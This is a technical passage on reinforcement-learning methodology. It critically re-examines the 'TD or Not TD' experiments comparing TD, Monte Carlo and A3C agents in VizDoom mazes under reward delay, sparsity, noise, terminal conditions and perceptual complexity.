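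### Reading the change in the gap

Let $A_1$ and $B_1$ be the scores of two algorithms at the first level, and $A_2$ and $B_2$ their scores at the second. The interaction is the change in the gap:

$$\text{interaction}=(A_2-B_2)-(A_1-B_1).$$

If A leads B by 5 points at the first level and by 20 at the second, the interaction is 15 points. The gap at a single level reflects every difference between the two algorithms, including bugs and unequal tuning. If poor tuning lowers B's score by 10 points at both levels, subtracting one gap from the other removes that effect. But if it lowers B's score by 10 points at the first level and 25 at the second, the interaction still includes 15 points caused by tuning.

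Limits on the score can also create an interaction. In Dosovitskiy and Koltun's square room, Direct Future Prediction finished with 97.7 units of health and A3C with 97.5. With the maze scores above, the interaction is $24.8-0.2=24.6$. However, health can't exceed 100, so there was almost no room for a gap in the first scenario (a ceiling effect). In the base maze of health gathering, an agent that collects 40 kits gets twice the reward of one that collects 20, yet both can finish close to full health, because a kit picked up at full health adds nothing to the health score.

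A floor effect can also hide differences between algorithms. An agent that dies at step 150 and one that dies at step 500 may both score about zero. When Amiranashvili and colleagues delayed rewards by 32 steps, every algorithm fell to a trivial score, so the small gaps at that level don't show that the algorithms cope equally well. A level is informative when at least one algorithm scores well above the floor and well below the ceiling.

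Even away from the limits, an interaction can depend on the scale of the score. Suppose A collects 40 kits and B collects 20 at one level, while A collects 20 and B collects 10 at the next. A's lead falls from 20 kits to 10, an interaction of −10, but A collects twice as many as B at both levels. On a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios become equal distances, the interaction is zero. Psychologists call an interaction "removable" if a change of scale can make it disappear. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, warn that such an interaction doesn't support unambiguous conclusions about underlying processes. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, list floor and ceiling effects on bounded scales among the situations where this matters.

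The problem can be large in real data. Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, studied about 300,000 people and found that the genetic effect on height in centimetres differed between men and women ($p=2\times10^{-29}$), but found no significant difference on a logarithmic scale ($p=0.09$). The genes seem to change height by a percentage, and the same percentage is more centimetres in a taller person.

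An interaction is safer to interpret when the algorithms' ranking reverses. If A averages more than B at one level of the factor and less at the next, converting the averages to another scale cannot remove the reversal as long as the conversion preserves their order. Converting each episode's score before averaging still could, if a few extreme episodes largely determine the average. Interpreting a lead that only shrinks takes more care and, ideally, a reason for preferring one scale.

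### Three algorithms in one framework

Amiranashvili and colleagues implemented three algorithms in the same software, with 16 parallel threads and nearly identical networks. The first is n-step Q, the TD agent that produced the 20-step Q scores on Atari. The second is Q_MC, the finite-horizon Monte Carlo agent from the same games. It is n-step Q with a different target, and a simplified form of Direct Future Prediction, which predicts measurements such as health and ammunition separately instead of a single reward. The third is A3C, which also trains a separate policy. Comparing n-step Q with Q_MC is meant to show the effect of the target, and comparing n-step Q with A3C is meant to show the effect of the separate policy.

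The first of these comparisons changes a little more than the target. Q_MC predicts the returns over six horizons, from 1 to 32 steps, and chooses the action with the highest value of

$$0.5\,Q^{(8)}+0.5\,Q^{(16)}+Q^{(32)}.$$

A reward up to 8 steps away appears in all three terms and has a weight of 2. The weight is 1.5 at 9 to 16 steps, 1 at 17 to 32 steps, and 0 beyond that. Q_MC has no discount factor, but this weighting has much the same effect, since a reward 32 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. In n-step Q, which has $\gamma=0.99$, the same reward counts 72% as much as an immediate one, and more distant rewards still have some weight.

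The algorithms also use their data differently. Each update in n-step Q combines targets of every rollout length from 1 to $n$. Q_MC can't do this, because returns over different horizons are different quantities, so it uses the six separate predictions instead. Amiranashvili and colleagues tested both algorithms with and without these refinements. The maze scores are final health, and the battle score is the number of monsters killed.

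| Agent | 16-kit maze | 4-kit maze | Battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q_MC, six horizons | 77.1 | 56.3 | 35.9 |
| Q_MC, one horizon | 78.2 | 55.9 | 30.9 |
| 20-step Q, mixed rollouts | 78.3 | 55.3 | 32.4 |
| 20-step Q, constant rollout | 69.0 | 45.5 | 23.5 |

The two algorithms are about level in both mazes with the refinements, but Q_MC leads by 9.2 and 10.4 points without them. The main experiments compare each algorithm in its better form, which is reasonable. However, mixing rollouts adds about 10 points to 20-step Q's score in the mazes, while the extra horizons add almost nothing to Q_MC's. The tie is therefore between two complete agents, and it doesn't mean that swapping one target for the other makes no difference.

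The study has five sequences:

| Factor | Levels | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward type | 1 per kit, or the change in health divided by 30 | The new reward also penalises the steady loss of health |
| Reward delay | 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 steps | The health from a kit arrives late too |
| Reward sparsity | 16, 4 or 2 kits | Health declines more slowly with fewer kits |
| Terminal states | Episode ends after 1, 2 or 3 kits, or has no kit limit | Collecting more kits takes more exploration |
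| Perceptual complexity | Two grid worlds, a maze with fixed textures, a maze with 90 sets of textures | The grid worlds have a different layout and different actions |

### Changing only the rollout length

Before running these sequences, Amiranashvili and colleagues kept the environment fixed and varied the rollout length of n-step Q and A3C from a single step to the whole episode. They did this in the 16-kit maze, the 4-kit maze and the battle scenario. A rollout of 20 steps was best for n-step Q in all three and close to the best overall for A3C. Much shorter or longer rollouts lowered the scores. Richard Sutton had found the same pattern in 1988, when mixtures of TD and Monte Carlo beat either method alone on small prediction problems.

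This is the study's cleanest test of bootstrapping because the goal stays the same throughout. At its longest setting, n-step Q is a Monte Carlo method for the discounted return, and it does worse than the mixture. The good results of Q_MC in other experiments therefore apply only to Monte Carlo with a short horizon.

In the original algorithms, varying $n$ also changes the batch size, because an agent usually updates its network after each rollout. A 5-step agent therefore learns from batches of 5 steps and a 20-step agent from batches of 20. A small batch could harm A3C's policy training for reasons unrelated to the TD target, so Amiranashvili and colleagues gave the 5-step agents batches of four rollouts, or 20 steps.

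They describe this correction only for rollouts shorter than 20 steps. With longer rollouts, the batch presumably still grew, so the agent made fewer updates in the same amount of training. This could explain part of the decline beyond 20 steps. They prefer the explanation that long sums of rewards make noisy targets. Their results for Q_MC support this, since it also gets worse when its horizon grows beyond 32 steps, even though its batch size stays at 20.

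### Ending the episode after a few kits

The sequence on terminal states tests whether the algorithms can learn from a reward that arrives as the episode ends. The environment is the maze with four kits, and the episode ends once the agent has collected $m$ of them. With $m=1$, the only reward comes at the last step. As $m$ grows, more rewards come before it.

| Kit limit | 20-step Q | Q_MC | *20-step Q minus Q_MC* | 5-step Q | 20-step A3C | 5-step A3C |
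|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m=1$ | 75.9 | 43.3 | *32.6* | 74.3 | 64.7 | 61.1 |
| $m=2$ | 75.5 | 64.0 | *11.5* | 71.3 | 58.2 | 52.3 |
| $m=3$ | 71.8 | 64.1 | *7.7* | 67.5 | 53.7 | 45.7 |
| No limit | 55.3 | 56.3 | *−1.0* | 48.9 | 42.3 | 34.1 |

The interaction between 20-step Q and Q_MC is $11.5-32.6=-21.1$ from $m=1$ to $m=2$, and $-1.0-11.5=-12.5$ from $m=2$ to no limit. Over the whole sequence, the gap moves by 33.6 points in favour of Q_MC. With no limit, Q_MC leads by one point, which is too little to count as a reversal with three runs per agent. The comparison with 20-step A3C is clearer, since Q_MC trails it by 21.4 points at $m=1$ and leads by 5.8 at $m=2$.

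Q_MC improves relative to 20-step Q in both interactions, but for different reasons. Between $m=1$ and $m=2$, Q_MC gains 20.7 points and 20-step Q hardly moves. Between $m=2$ and no limit, 20-step Q loses 20.2 points and Q_MC loses only 7.7. If $m$ changed only the importance of the final reward, it would be hard to explain why the TD agents get worse as that reward matters less.

Amiranashvili and colleagues noticed this and identified a confound, which is that a larger $m$ also demands better exploration. One kit is usually easy to find, but an agent that needs several is more likely to face a new kit in a part of the maze that is hard to reach. To check, they took a 20-step Q agent that scored 55.3 when trained and tested without a limit, and tested it at $m=1$ with no further training. It scored 75.9, the same as the agent trained at $m=1$, so the drop to 55.3 comes from the harder task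 and not from worse learning. Because of this confound, they left the results beyond $m=2$ out of the main paper.

The check would have been just as useful for Q_MC, but the paper doesn't report one. If a Q_MC agent trained without a limit scored about 75 at $m=1$, the network and the action rule would be good enough for the task, and the 43.3 would have to be due to the training targets.

The score's meaning also changes along the sequence. With no limit, final health shows whether the agent kept finding kits for a whole minute, while at $m=1$ it mostly shows how quickly the agent found a single kit. A difference of 10 points may not reflect the same difference in skill in both cases, so the exact size of the second interaction means little. These problems affect the first interaction less, since 20-step Q scores almost the same at $m=1$ and $m=2$.

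### Monte Carlo learning or the treatment of the last steps?

Amiranashvili and colleagues attribute Q_MC's low score at $m=1$ to its finite horizon. Their published pseudocode suggests a more specific cause. For each state, the program sums the rewards in the window that follows and uses the total as the training target. If the episode ends inside the window, it multiplies the training error by zero, so the network learns nothing from that target.

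The five-step episode from the introduction to returns illustrates the effect. Its rewards were 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1, and its horizon of $\tau=2$ covered three rewards.

| Starting step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards in the window | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Target if missing rewards count as 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Target in the pseudocode | 1 | 1 | none | none | none |

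The second kit, which the agent picks up on the last step, does not appear in any of the remaining targets. At $m=1$ this is true of every kit, so an agent that followed the pseudocode exactly would train only on targets of 0 and never learn that kits are worth anything.

Such an agent seems unlikely to score 43.3. In the maze with two kits, random movement finds one about every 6,440 steps. With four kits it might take half as long, but an agent that finds nothing is dead by step 267, so random movement should score below 10. A network that has learned nothing about kits might explore more efficiently than random movement, but probably not well enough to reach 43.3. The program that produced the results therefore probably differed from the pseudocode.

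The main text of the paper also differs from it, because Amiranashvili and colleagues write there that a terminal reward contributes to one update per episode. That could happen if the program recorded the end of the episode one step after the reward, because the window that ends exactly at the kit would then be kept for each horizon. This is a guess that someone could check in the code. In either version, Q_MC loses nearly all of its useful data at $m=1$. If missing rewards counted as zero, the kit would appear in up to 33 targets at the longest horizon, instead of one or none.

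The TD agents don't have this handicap. In Mnih and colleagues' pseudocode, n-step Q and A3C keep the rewards from a rollout that reaches the end of the episode and set the value of everything afterwards to zero. Up to 20 states before the kit then get correct targets, from 1 for the last state down to $0.99^{19}=0.83$, and in later episodes bootstrapping carries this information to earlier states.

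Monte Carlo learning does not require the program to discard targets that extend past the end of an episode. McGill University's *Lecture 8* (2026), which reproduces the standard textbook treatment, counts rewards after the end as zero, so a return that runs past the end equals the full return. Intel Labs' *Source code for rl_coach.agents.dfp_agent*, an implementation of Direct Future Prediction, lets the user choose how to handle these targets.

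Discarding these steps makes sense in the base task. Most good agents are still alive at step 525, when the time limit ends the episode. The rewards that would have followed are unknown, and counting them as zero would teach the agent that kits lose their value late in the episode. Discarding also removes little data, at most 32 or 33 of the 525 steps. With $m=1$, however, the episode ends because the agent succeeded, and the same rule removes the success from the data.

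Another comparison within the sequence is also evidence against the finite horizon as the main cause. Without a limit on kits, Q_MC ties with 20-step Q, although the horizon, maze and number of kits are the same as at $m=1$. The difference is that each kit now appears in a full set of targets, unless it comes near the end of the episode. The jump at $m=2$ is consistent with this explanation, because the first kit no longer ends the episode and enters the training data normally if the second comes more than 32 steps later.

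So the weakness at $m=1$ probably comes from how Q_MC treats the end of an episode, and the result is poor evidence against Monte Carlo learning. Two further experiments, which Amiranashvili and colleagues do not report, could confirm this. One is to retrain Q_MC at $m=1$ with the missing rewards set to zero. If its score rises to about 75, the discarded targets were the cause. The other is to run n-step Q at $m=1$ with rollouts that last the whole episode, which gives Monte Carlo learning with no horizon and no discarded targets.

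The same treatment of final steps could also have lowered some of Q_MC's Atari scores. It is unlikely to have lowered the Pong score, because a game ends only when one player reaches 21 points, so the discarded targets would be a small share of the data. The effect could be much larger in a game where the agent often loses lives, if each lost life ended a training episode.

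## Sparse, delayed and noisy rewards

Three of the sequences in *TD or Not TD* keep the maze's layout but make its rewards sparser, more delayed or noisier. These factors are easy to confuse because hard tasks often combine them. For example, *Deep Exploration with PAC-Bayes* (Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues, 2024) uses "delayed" for tasks that give no reward until the agent solves them, which most researchers would call sparse.

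To see how sparse, delayed and noisy rewards differ, suppose an agent walks along a short corridor for eight steps and picks up a health kit at steps 1, 3 and 5.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparser | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delayed by 2 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noisy | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

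The sparser version has one kit instead of three. In the delayed version, all three rewards arrive two steps late. In the noisy version, each kit gives a reward of 0.5 or 1.5 at random, which averages 1. Each version changes only one factor, but this can still have side effects. For example, removing two kits lowers the best possible total reward from 3 to 1, unless the remaining kit gives a reward of 3.

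The agent receives the reward for a kit on the step when it touches the kit, so a kit ten steps away is not a delayed reward in this sense.

### Fewer health kits

The sparsity sequence has mazes with 16, 4 and 2 kits. Health falls more slowly in the sparser mazes, in proportion to the square root of the number of kits. With 2 kits, this gives a loss of $6\sqrt{2/16}=2.12$ every 8 steps, which Amiranashvili and colleagues rounded to 2.

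| Kits in the maze | Loss every 8 steps | Steps that one kit lasts | Fewest kits needed to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 | 27 | 15 |
| 4 | 3 | 53 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 80 | 2 |

The last column assumes that the agent starts with full health and has to survive 525 steps. The adjustment keeps the achievable health roughly the same, although Amiranashvili and colleagues describe it as keeping the achievable reward fixed. The number of rewards an agent needs falls from 15 to 2.

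In the 16-kit maze, Q_MC, 20-step Q and 20-step A3C score within 4% of one another. Q_MC and 20-step Q stay about level in the sparser mazes, while A3C falls behind. With four kits, A3C scores 42.3 and Q_MC scores 56.3. A3C trailed Q_MC by at most about 2 points in the 16-kit maze, so the gap grows by at least 12 points when there are only four kits.

Bootstrapping alone can't explain this, because 20-step Q bootstraps over the same number of steps and doesn't fall behind. Exploration is a more likely cause. The two Q agents take random actions with a probability that falls slowly from 1 to 0.01 over the first 50 million steps, whereas A3C draws its actions from its learned policy and can start repeating the same behaviour much earlier. Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues (2019) found a similar difference using *MDP Playground*, a generator of small artificial tasks. DQN and Rainbow learned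 even when few states gave a reward, while A3C did better as rewards became denser. Rajan and colleagues also suspect weak exploration, but A3C with a memory showed the opposite trend, so the cause remains uncertain.

Amiranashvili and colleagues were surprised that Q_MC succeeded with two kits. A human player needs an average of 44 steps to get from one kit to the next in that maze, but Q_MC's longest horizon is 32 steps. They write that this makes any real success seem impossible.

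This is less surprising than it sounds, because a target can include a kit even when the horizon is shorter than the gap between kits. Each kit appears in the longest-horizon targets of up to 33 steps, the last of which is the step when the agent picks it up. If pickups came exactly 44 steps apart, 75% of all steps would have a kit in their target. If a pickup were equally likely at every step, with the same average gap, the share would still be 53%. Even an agent that collected a kit only every 80 steps, just enough to keep its health steady, would have one in about 41% of its targets.

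The steps when no kit is within reach still need an explanation. Amiranashvili and colleagues suggest that Monte Carlo targets train the network's vision especially well, and that this makes up for the short horizon. Their evidence comes from other experiments. The sparsity sequence can't test the idea because the images hardly change from maze to maze. Q_MC and 20-step Q also perform about equally in all three mazes, so the explanation requires the benefit of better vision to roughly cancel the handicap of the short horizon in each one.

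A simpler explanation is that a longer horizon is of little use here. The network receives only the current image and a few readings, so it has no record of which corridors the agent has searched, and new kits appear at random places. No algorithm could therefore plan a 44-step route to a kit unless the kit was already in view. The agent can only keep moving into promising parts of the maze, and a 32-step target is long enough for it to learn this. An open corridor leads to a kit within 32 steps more often than a dead end does, so its predicted return is higher even when no kit is visible.

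One way to test this would be to put the two kits in fixed places and tell the agents where they are in the maze. Planning ahead would then help, and Q_MC should fall behind if its horizon is a handicap. If it still kept up, the explanation based on vision would be more plausible.

The sequence also doesn't test extremely sparse rewards. In the two-kit maze, random movement finds a kit about every 6,440 steps, so 60 million steps would still find about 9,300. In other tasks, random exploration may find no reward. Sohn, Lee and colleagues (2021) report in *Shortest-Path Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Reward Tasks* that PPO scored zero on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The tie between Q_MC and 20-step Q doesn't show how either method would perform on such tasks, where both might fail.

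### What a delay hides

In the delay sequence, the reward for a kit and its 20 units of health arrive 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 steps after the agent collects it. A 2-step delay is only about 0.2 seconds of game time, but it lowers the scores of Q_MC and the 20-step TD agents by 8–12% and those of the 5-step TD agents by 30–40%. At 8 steps, Q_MC and the 20-step agents lose 30–70%, and the 5-step agents can hardly survive to the end of an episode. At 32 steps, every agent's score is trivial. Q_MC's score falls most slowly as the delay grows, and Amiranashvili and colleagues report that it consistently beats the other agents.

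A two-step delay probably hurts performance so much because it hides part of the state. Discounting can't explain the drop, since with $\gamma=0.99$ a reward loses only 2% of its value in two steps.

Let $c_t$ be 1 if the agent collects a kit at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. With a delay of $d$ steps, the reward is $r_t=c_{t-d}$. The next $d$ rewards, from $r_t$ to $r_{t+d-1}$, therefore depend on

$$c_{t-d},\;c_{t-d+1},\;\ldots,\;c_{t-1}.$$

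The agent has to remember the last $d$ steps to know what is pending, because the current image doesn't show it and the health reading is delayed too. More generally, Rajan and colleagues state that when a sequence of $n$ steps earns the reward, the agent needs the last $n+d$ observations and actions to choose optimally.

Missing information of this kind harms TD more than Monte Carlo. Suppose an agent comes to a fork where only the left path has a kit, but the images afterwards are the same on both paths. The reward arrives two steps after the choice, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and so far the agent has gone left half the time.

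| Target | Going left | Going right |
|---|---|---|
| One-step TD | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Two-step TD | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Three-step TD | 0.810 | 0 |
| Monte Carlo | 0.810 | 0 |

One step after the fork, the true value is 0.9 if the agent went left and 0 if it went right. The network can't distinguish these situations, so it learns the average, 0.45, and the one-step target is $0.9\times0.45=0.405$ for both choices. More training doesn't change this. The two-step target has the same problem, but the three-step target includes the reward. In general, an $n$-step target gives credit for collecting a kit only if $n$ is at least $d+1$.

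We can use the same reasoning to predict how well each agent in the maze should cope with the delayed reward. The next table counts the steps, up to and including the pickup, whose targets can contain that reward.

| Delay | 5-step TD | 20-step TD | Q_MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 33 |
| 2 | 3 | 18 | 31 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 29 |
| 8 | 0 | 12 | 25 |
| 16 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| 32 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This fits the results well. The 5-step agents' performance drops first, and they fail at a delay of 8, where their count reaches zero. At a delay of 32, Q_MC has only one useful target per kit, which isn't enough for it to learn to walk towards one. Bootstrapping can pass credit further back along the approach, while the kit is still in view, but not across the delay. The TD agents are also worse off than their counts suggest, because they train on a mixture of rollout lengths, and many of the shorter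 rollouts end before the reward arrives.

Q_MC's count barely changes at a delay of 2, so its loss there needs another explanation. The delay makes its targets noisier, because identical images can come with or without a pending reward. A small part of the loss may also come from the start of each episode, when no new health can arrive for the first $d$ steps. Compared with an agent that picks up kits at the steady rate, the agent is then short by about 1.5 units of health at a delay of 2 and 24 units at a delay of 32. This deficit lasts until it next reaches full health.

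The sequence therefore varies partial observability along with delay, and Q_MC's advantage may be due to the missing information. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could show every agent a list of its pending rewards. The best route through the maze would hardly change, because a pending kit seldom affects where the agent should go next. If the TD agents then caught up, the missing information would explain Q_MC's advantage.

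The effect also appears without complicated images. In Rajan and colleagues' small tasks, where the agent sees the full state when there is no delay, longer delays lowered the scores of DQN, Rainbow and A3C. Delays hurt Rainbow somewhat less than DQN, and hurt A3C the most. Simple algorithms that store values in a table instead of using a neural network gave similar results.

A delay in carrying out actions is a different problem, although it also hides information. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) notes that delayed feedback can break the assumption that the agent sees the whole state. In *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021) studied agents whose actions take effect $m$ steps late. Adding the last $m$ actions to the state is the obvious remedy, but with 4 actions and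 a delay of 8 steps it turns each state into $4^8=65{,}536$ states. They proved that an agent can do without these added actions if its policy may change over time.

### Rewards based on the change in health

To test noise, Amiranashvili and colleagues replaced the reward of 1 per kit with the change in health divided by 30. A kit was worth 0.67 if the agent's health was 80 or less, 0.17 if it was 95 and nothing if it was 100. The agent also received a penalty of 0.2 every eighth step. Q_MC scored within 1% of its earlier result, but the TD agents did significantly worse, especially with 5-step rollouts. The researchers concluded that Monte Carlo training is more robust to noisy rewards.

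The new reward does fluctuate more, but it also changes the goal. Without discounting, its sum over an episode is

$$\sum_t \frac{h_{t+1}-h_t}{30}=\frac{h_{\text{end}}-h_{\text{start}}}{30},$$

where $h_t$ is the agent's health at step $t$. This is the final health that the experimenters report, up to a constant and a scale. The old reward counted kits, including those that an agent with full health wastes. One might expect every agent to score better when its reward matches the reported score, which makes the TD agents' decline more striking but also harder to interpret.

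Much of the fluctuation is predictable. The value of a kit depends on the agent's health, which the network receives as an input. The penalty comes every eighth step, so a network that also receives the current time step can predict it. Amiranashvili and colleagues' supplement lists the time step among the inputs, but the main text mentions only health. If the network didn't receive the time step, the penalty would be another piece of hidden information, and TD would again be at a disadvantage.

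Purely random noise should favour short TD rollouts. Suppose every reward had independent noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Q_MC's longest target adds up 33 rewards, so its noise would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{33}\,\sigma\approx5.7\sigma$. A 5-step TD target would have reward noise of about $2.2\sigma$, plus any error in the value estimate. The 5-step agents should then cope best, but in the maze they lost the most performance. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the effect of this particular reward, but it only weakly supports conclusions about noise in general.

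A cleaner experiment would keep the reward of 1 per kit and add random noise that averages zero. Rajan and colleagues added such noise in their small tasks, and DQN, Rainbow and A3C still made progress when its standard deviation was 1, as large as the reward. They didn't test a finite-horizon Monte Carlo agent, so their results don't show how one would compare with these algorithms under noise.

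*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) got better results with TD than with Monte Carlo when training a network to estimate, at each moment, the probability that a robot would complete its task. Monte Carlo targets are 1 for every step of a successful attempt and 0 for every step of a failed one. If half of the attempts from some position succeed, each of these targets is off by 0.5. TD targets have less of this noise, and in simulated robot tasks they produced estimates that followed the robot's progress much more consistently over time. This measure suits TD, because TD trains each estimate towards the next one. Still, the data were limited and the outcome was uncertain, and Monte Carlo should do poorly under those conditions according to the textbook argument about variance.

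### Sparsity in space and in time

Removing health kits from the maze leaves fewer places that give a reward, and the agent has to act for longer to get one. *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) calls the first effect spatial sparsity and the second temporal sparsity, and presents a mathematical model in which each can vary independently.

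In the model, an agent has to reach a target in $D$-dimensional space. It chooses $M$ velocities, which add up to an endpoint, and then receives the return

$$G=c\,\exp\bigl(-\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\rho^2\bigr)-\text{effort}.$$

The first term rewards the agent for ending near the target. $\rho$ is the distance between the endpoint and the target, and $c$, which depends on $\kappa$ and $D$, is the reward for a direct hit. This reward falls off quickly beyond a distance of about $1/\sqrt{\kappa}$, so a larger $\kappa$ means more spatial sparsity. The second term is a small penalty that grows with the squares of the velocities. A larger $M$ means more temporal sparsity, because the agent has to work out how a larger number of actions contributed to one result.

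The agent learns by making actions more likely when the return is high. Let $E$ be the squared distance between its average endpoint and the target, in units that combine the target's width with the agent's random exploration. In the simplest version of the model, and ignoring the effort penalty, $E$ shrinks at a rate proportional to

$$E\,e^{-E/2}.$$

Learning is fast when the agent starts near the target, where the exponential factor is close to 1. An agent that starts far away almost never hits the target by chance, so it learns almost nothing. By Vastola and Rajan's formula, an agent that starts 6 units away takes roughly 9,000 times as long as one that starts 4 units away. The time also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

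The number of steps $M$ has no such effect, provided that the spread of the initial endpoints stays the same. The agent first learns to reach the target and then, in a second phase, straightens its path to save effort. Vastola and Rajan also found a way to avoid the exponential slowdown. If the agent explores more widely while it is far from the target, so that it still hits the target occasionally, the learning time grows only with the cube of the initial distance.

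The result on spatial sparsity is convincing, because any method that learns from rewards has to find some. The result on temporal sparsity depends more on the model's assumptions. The equations describe the average update over a very large number of episodes, which removes random variation. In practice, a single return has to serve as feedback for all $M$ actions, so luck in any one of them adds noise to the updates for the rest. The model leaves out this noise, which is a large part of why late feedback is hard to use. The model's agent also can't react to anything during an episode, and it has separate parameters for each time step. Vastola and Rajan say they don't expect the model to explain every environment.

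The model gives a reason to check how often an untrained agent finds a reward in the kit mazes. Even in the sparsest maze, an agent moving at random finds thousands of kits over a full training run, so learning is unlikely to almost stop in any of the three mazes.

### Making a standard task sparse or delayed

Most researchers change the reward in a standard task rather than build a maze for the purpose. This is quick but usually changes something else as well.

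| Method | Does the goal change? | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back each reward for $d$ steps | Hardly | Pending rewards are hidden, and some may never arrive |
| Pay the sum after each interval | Only through discounting | The agent can't see what it has earned so far |
| Pay everything at the end of the episode | Only through discounting | The same, over the whole episode |
| Pay only beyond a threshold | Often | Failed attempts can cost more than doing nothing |
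| Pay 1 for success and end the episode | Often | The agent needn't stay at the goal |

Delaying all reward until the end of an episode leaves the best policy unchanged if the agent adds up its rewards without discounting. With discounting, the delay can change the best policy. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 500 steps away is worth only 0.7% of its full value at the start. The agent also gains by finishing sooner if it expects a positive total and later if it expects a negative one.

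*Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) used this method to test an algorithm that doesn't bootstrap. The agent takes a command, such as a desired return and the number of steps to achieve it in, and learns from past episodes which actions fulfilled such commands. It kept much of its performance when all rewards were moved to the last step, while the standard algorithms became unstable, learned very slowly or failed.

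The exception was A2C, a version of A3C whose parallel agents wait for one another. With 20-step returns it could still learn LunarLander, a simulated landing task, but only with a few of the hyperparameter settings tried. Returns of 50 or 100 steps didn't work, so including more of the real reward in the target isn't always enough. Srivastava and colleagues ran each final comparison 20 times but searched for new hyperparameters only on LunarLander. On the other tasks every algorithm kept the settings chosen for frequent rewards, so tuning may explain some of the failures.

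These failures are compatible with Vastola and Rajan's finding that temporal sparsity is mild, because the standard algorithms learn from limited, noisy data and most of them rely on value estimates that the change makes less accurate.

*Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* (Han, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes problems that arise when a task gives the sum of its rewards at the end of each interval. That sum depends on everything the agent did in the interval, but an ordinary value function takes only the current state and action as input, so its estimate mixes in the effects of earlier actions. If the agent learns from stored experience, older versions of its policy chose many of those actions, and the estimate doesn't fit the current policy. The paper also gives an example where TD learning converges to misleading values even though the policy is already optimal.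 The reward is also noisy because it jumps between zero and a large sum.

To address this, they gave the value function the interval so far as input. They tested this on simulated movement tasks with intervals of 15 to 20 steps, and it beat SAC, a standard actor-critic algorithm, on many of them. This supports the view that hidden information causes much of the damage. But Srivastava and colleagues also gave DQN a memory and still couldn't train it on the delayed LunarLander. A network with a memory has to learn what to remember, which may be just as hard when the only feedback comes at the end.

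Changing which behaviour earns a reward has larger side effects. Tasdighi and colleagues made two harder versions of simulated walking tasks. The "delayed" version removes the reward for staying upright, and the "very delayed" version also withholds the reward for moving forward until the agent has covered a set distance. The agent still loses reward for using its motors, so one that tries and fails scores lower than one that stands still.

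On a simulated humanoid, the ranking of two algorithms reversed when the reward changed. With the original reward, DRND, which gives the agent a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, scored 5,144, and PBAC, Tasdighi and colleagues' own method, scored 2,372. In the "delayed" version, PBAC scored 690 and DRND 5.9. The scale of the averages can't explain a reversal, but this one isn't evidence about delay either, because the humanoid still immediately received its reward for moving forward. The "delayed" version removed a reward of 5 for every step the humanoid stayed upright, which Tasdighi and colleagues say is large enough for random exploration to do well.

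Sohn and colleagues made a smaller change of the same kind to Fetch, a set of tasks for a robot arm. They gave a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, and ended the episode at that point. An arm that knocks an object through the goal therefore gets the same reward as one that places it there. The only reward comes on the last step, so a comparison that included Q_MC would have the same problem with discarded targets as the maze that ends after one kit.

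The same delay can affect scores differently in different games. Rajan and colleagues added delays to four Atari games and trained agents on each for 10 million steps, with five runs per setting. Scores fell most on Qbert and often didn't fall at all on Breakout, with Beam Rider and Space Invaders in between. Their explanation is that Breakout already has long delays, because the ball has to travel to the bricks after the agent hits it, while Qbert has few. If so, the same number of added steps is a larger relative change in Qbert than in Breakout, but nobody has measured the games' original delays.

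## Perceptual complexity

Perceptual complexity is the difficulty of extracting the facts an agent needs from its observations. How hard a task is therefore depends partly on the form of those observations. For example, an agent that has to walk to the nearest health kit could receive the kits' coordinates, a map or a view from inside a maze. The network only has to compare a few numbers if it receives coordinates, but if it receives images, it first has to learn which of several thousand pixels show a kit.

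Amiranashvili and colleagues built four versions of health gathering, in rising order of perceptual complexity:

| Version | What the network receives |
|---|---|
| Coordinate grid | 10 numbers: the positions of the agent and four kits, nearest kit first |
| Coded grid | 128 zeros and ones: one entry per square for the agent and one per square for the kits |
| Basic maze | A grey image of 84 by 84 pixels and a few readings |
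| Textured maze | The same, but the maze switches between 90 sets of textures, changing after every episode |

Both grids are an open room of 8 by 8 squares. In the coordinate version, the agent doesn't have to work out which kit is nearest, because that kit's position always appears in the same two inputs. The coded version contains the same information, but the code doesn't show which squares are neighbours, so the network has to learn the room's geometry.

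### Why the training target might matter

TD targets contain an estimate from a network that may not yet recognise what is in the image. With $\gamma=0.99$, a 5-step target includes 95% of the error in that estimate, a 20-step target 82% and a Monte Carlo target none. If these errors are the main problem, harder images should reduce the performance of the 5-step agents most and Q_MC least.

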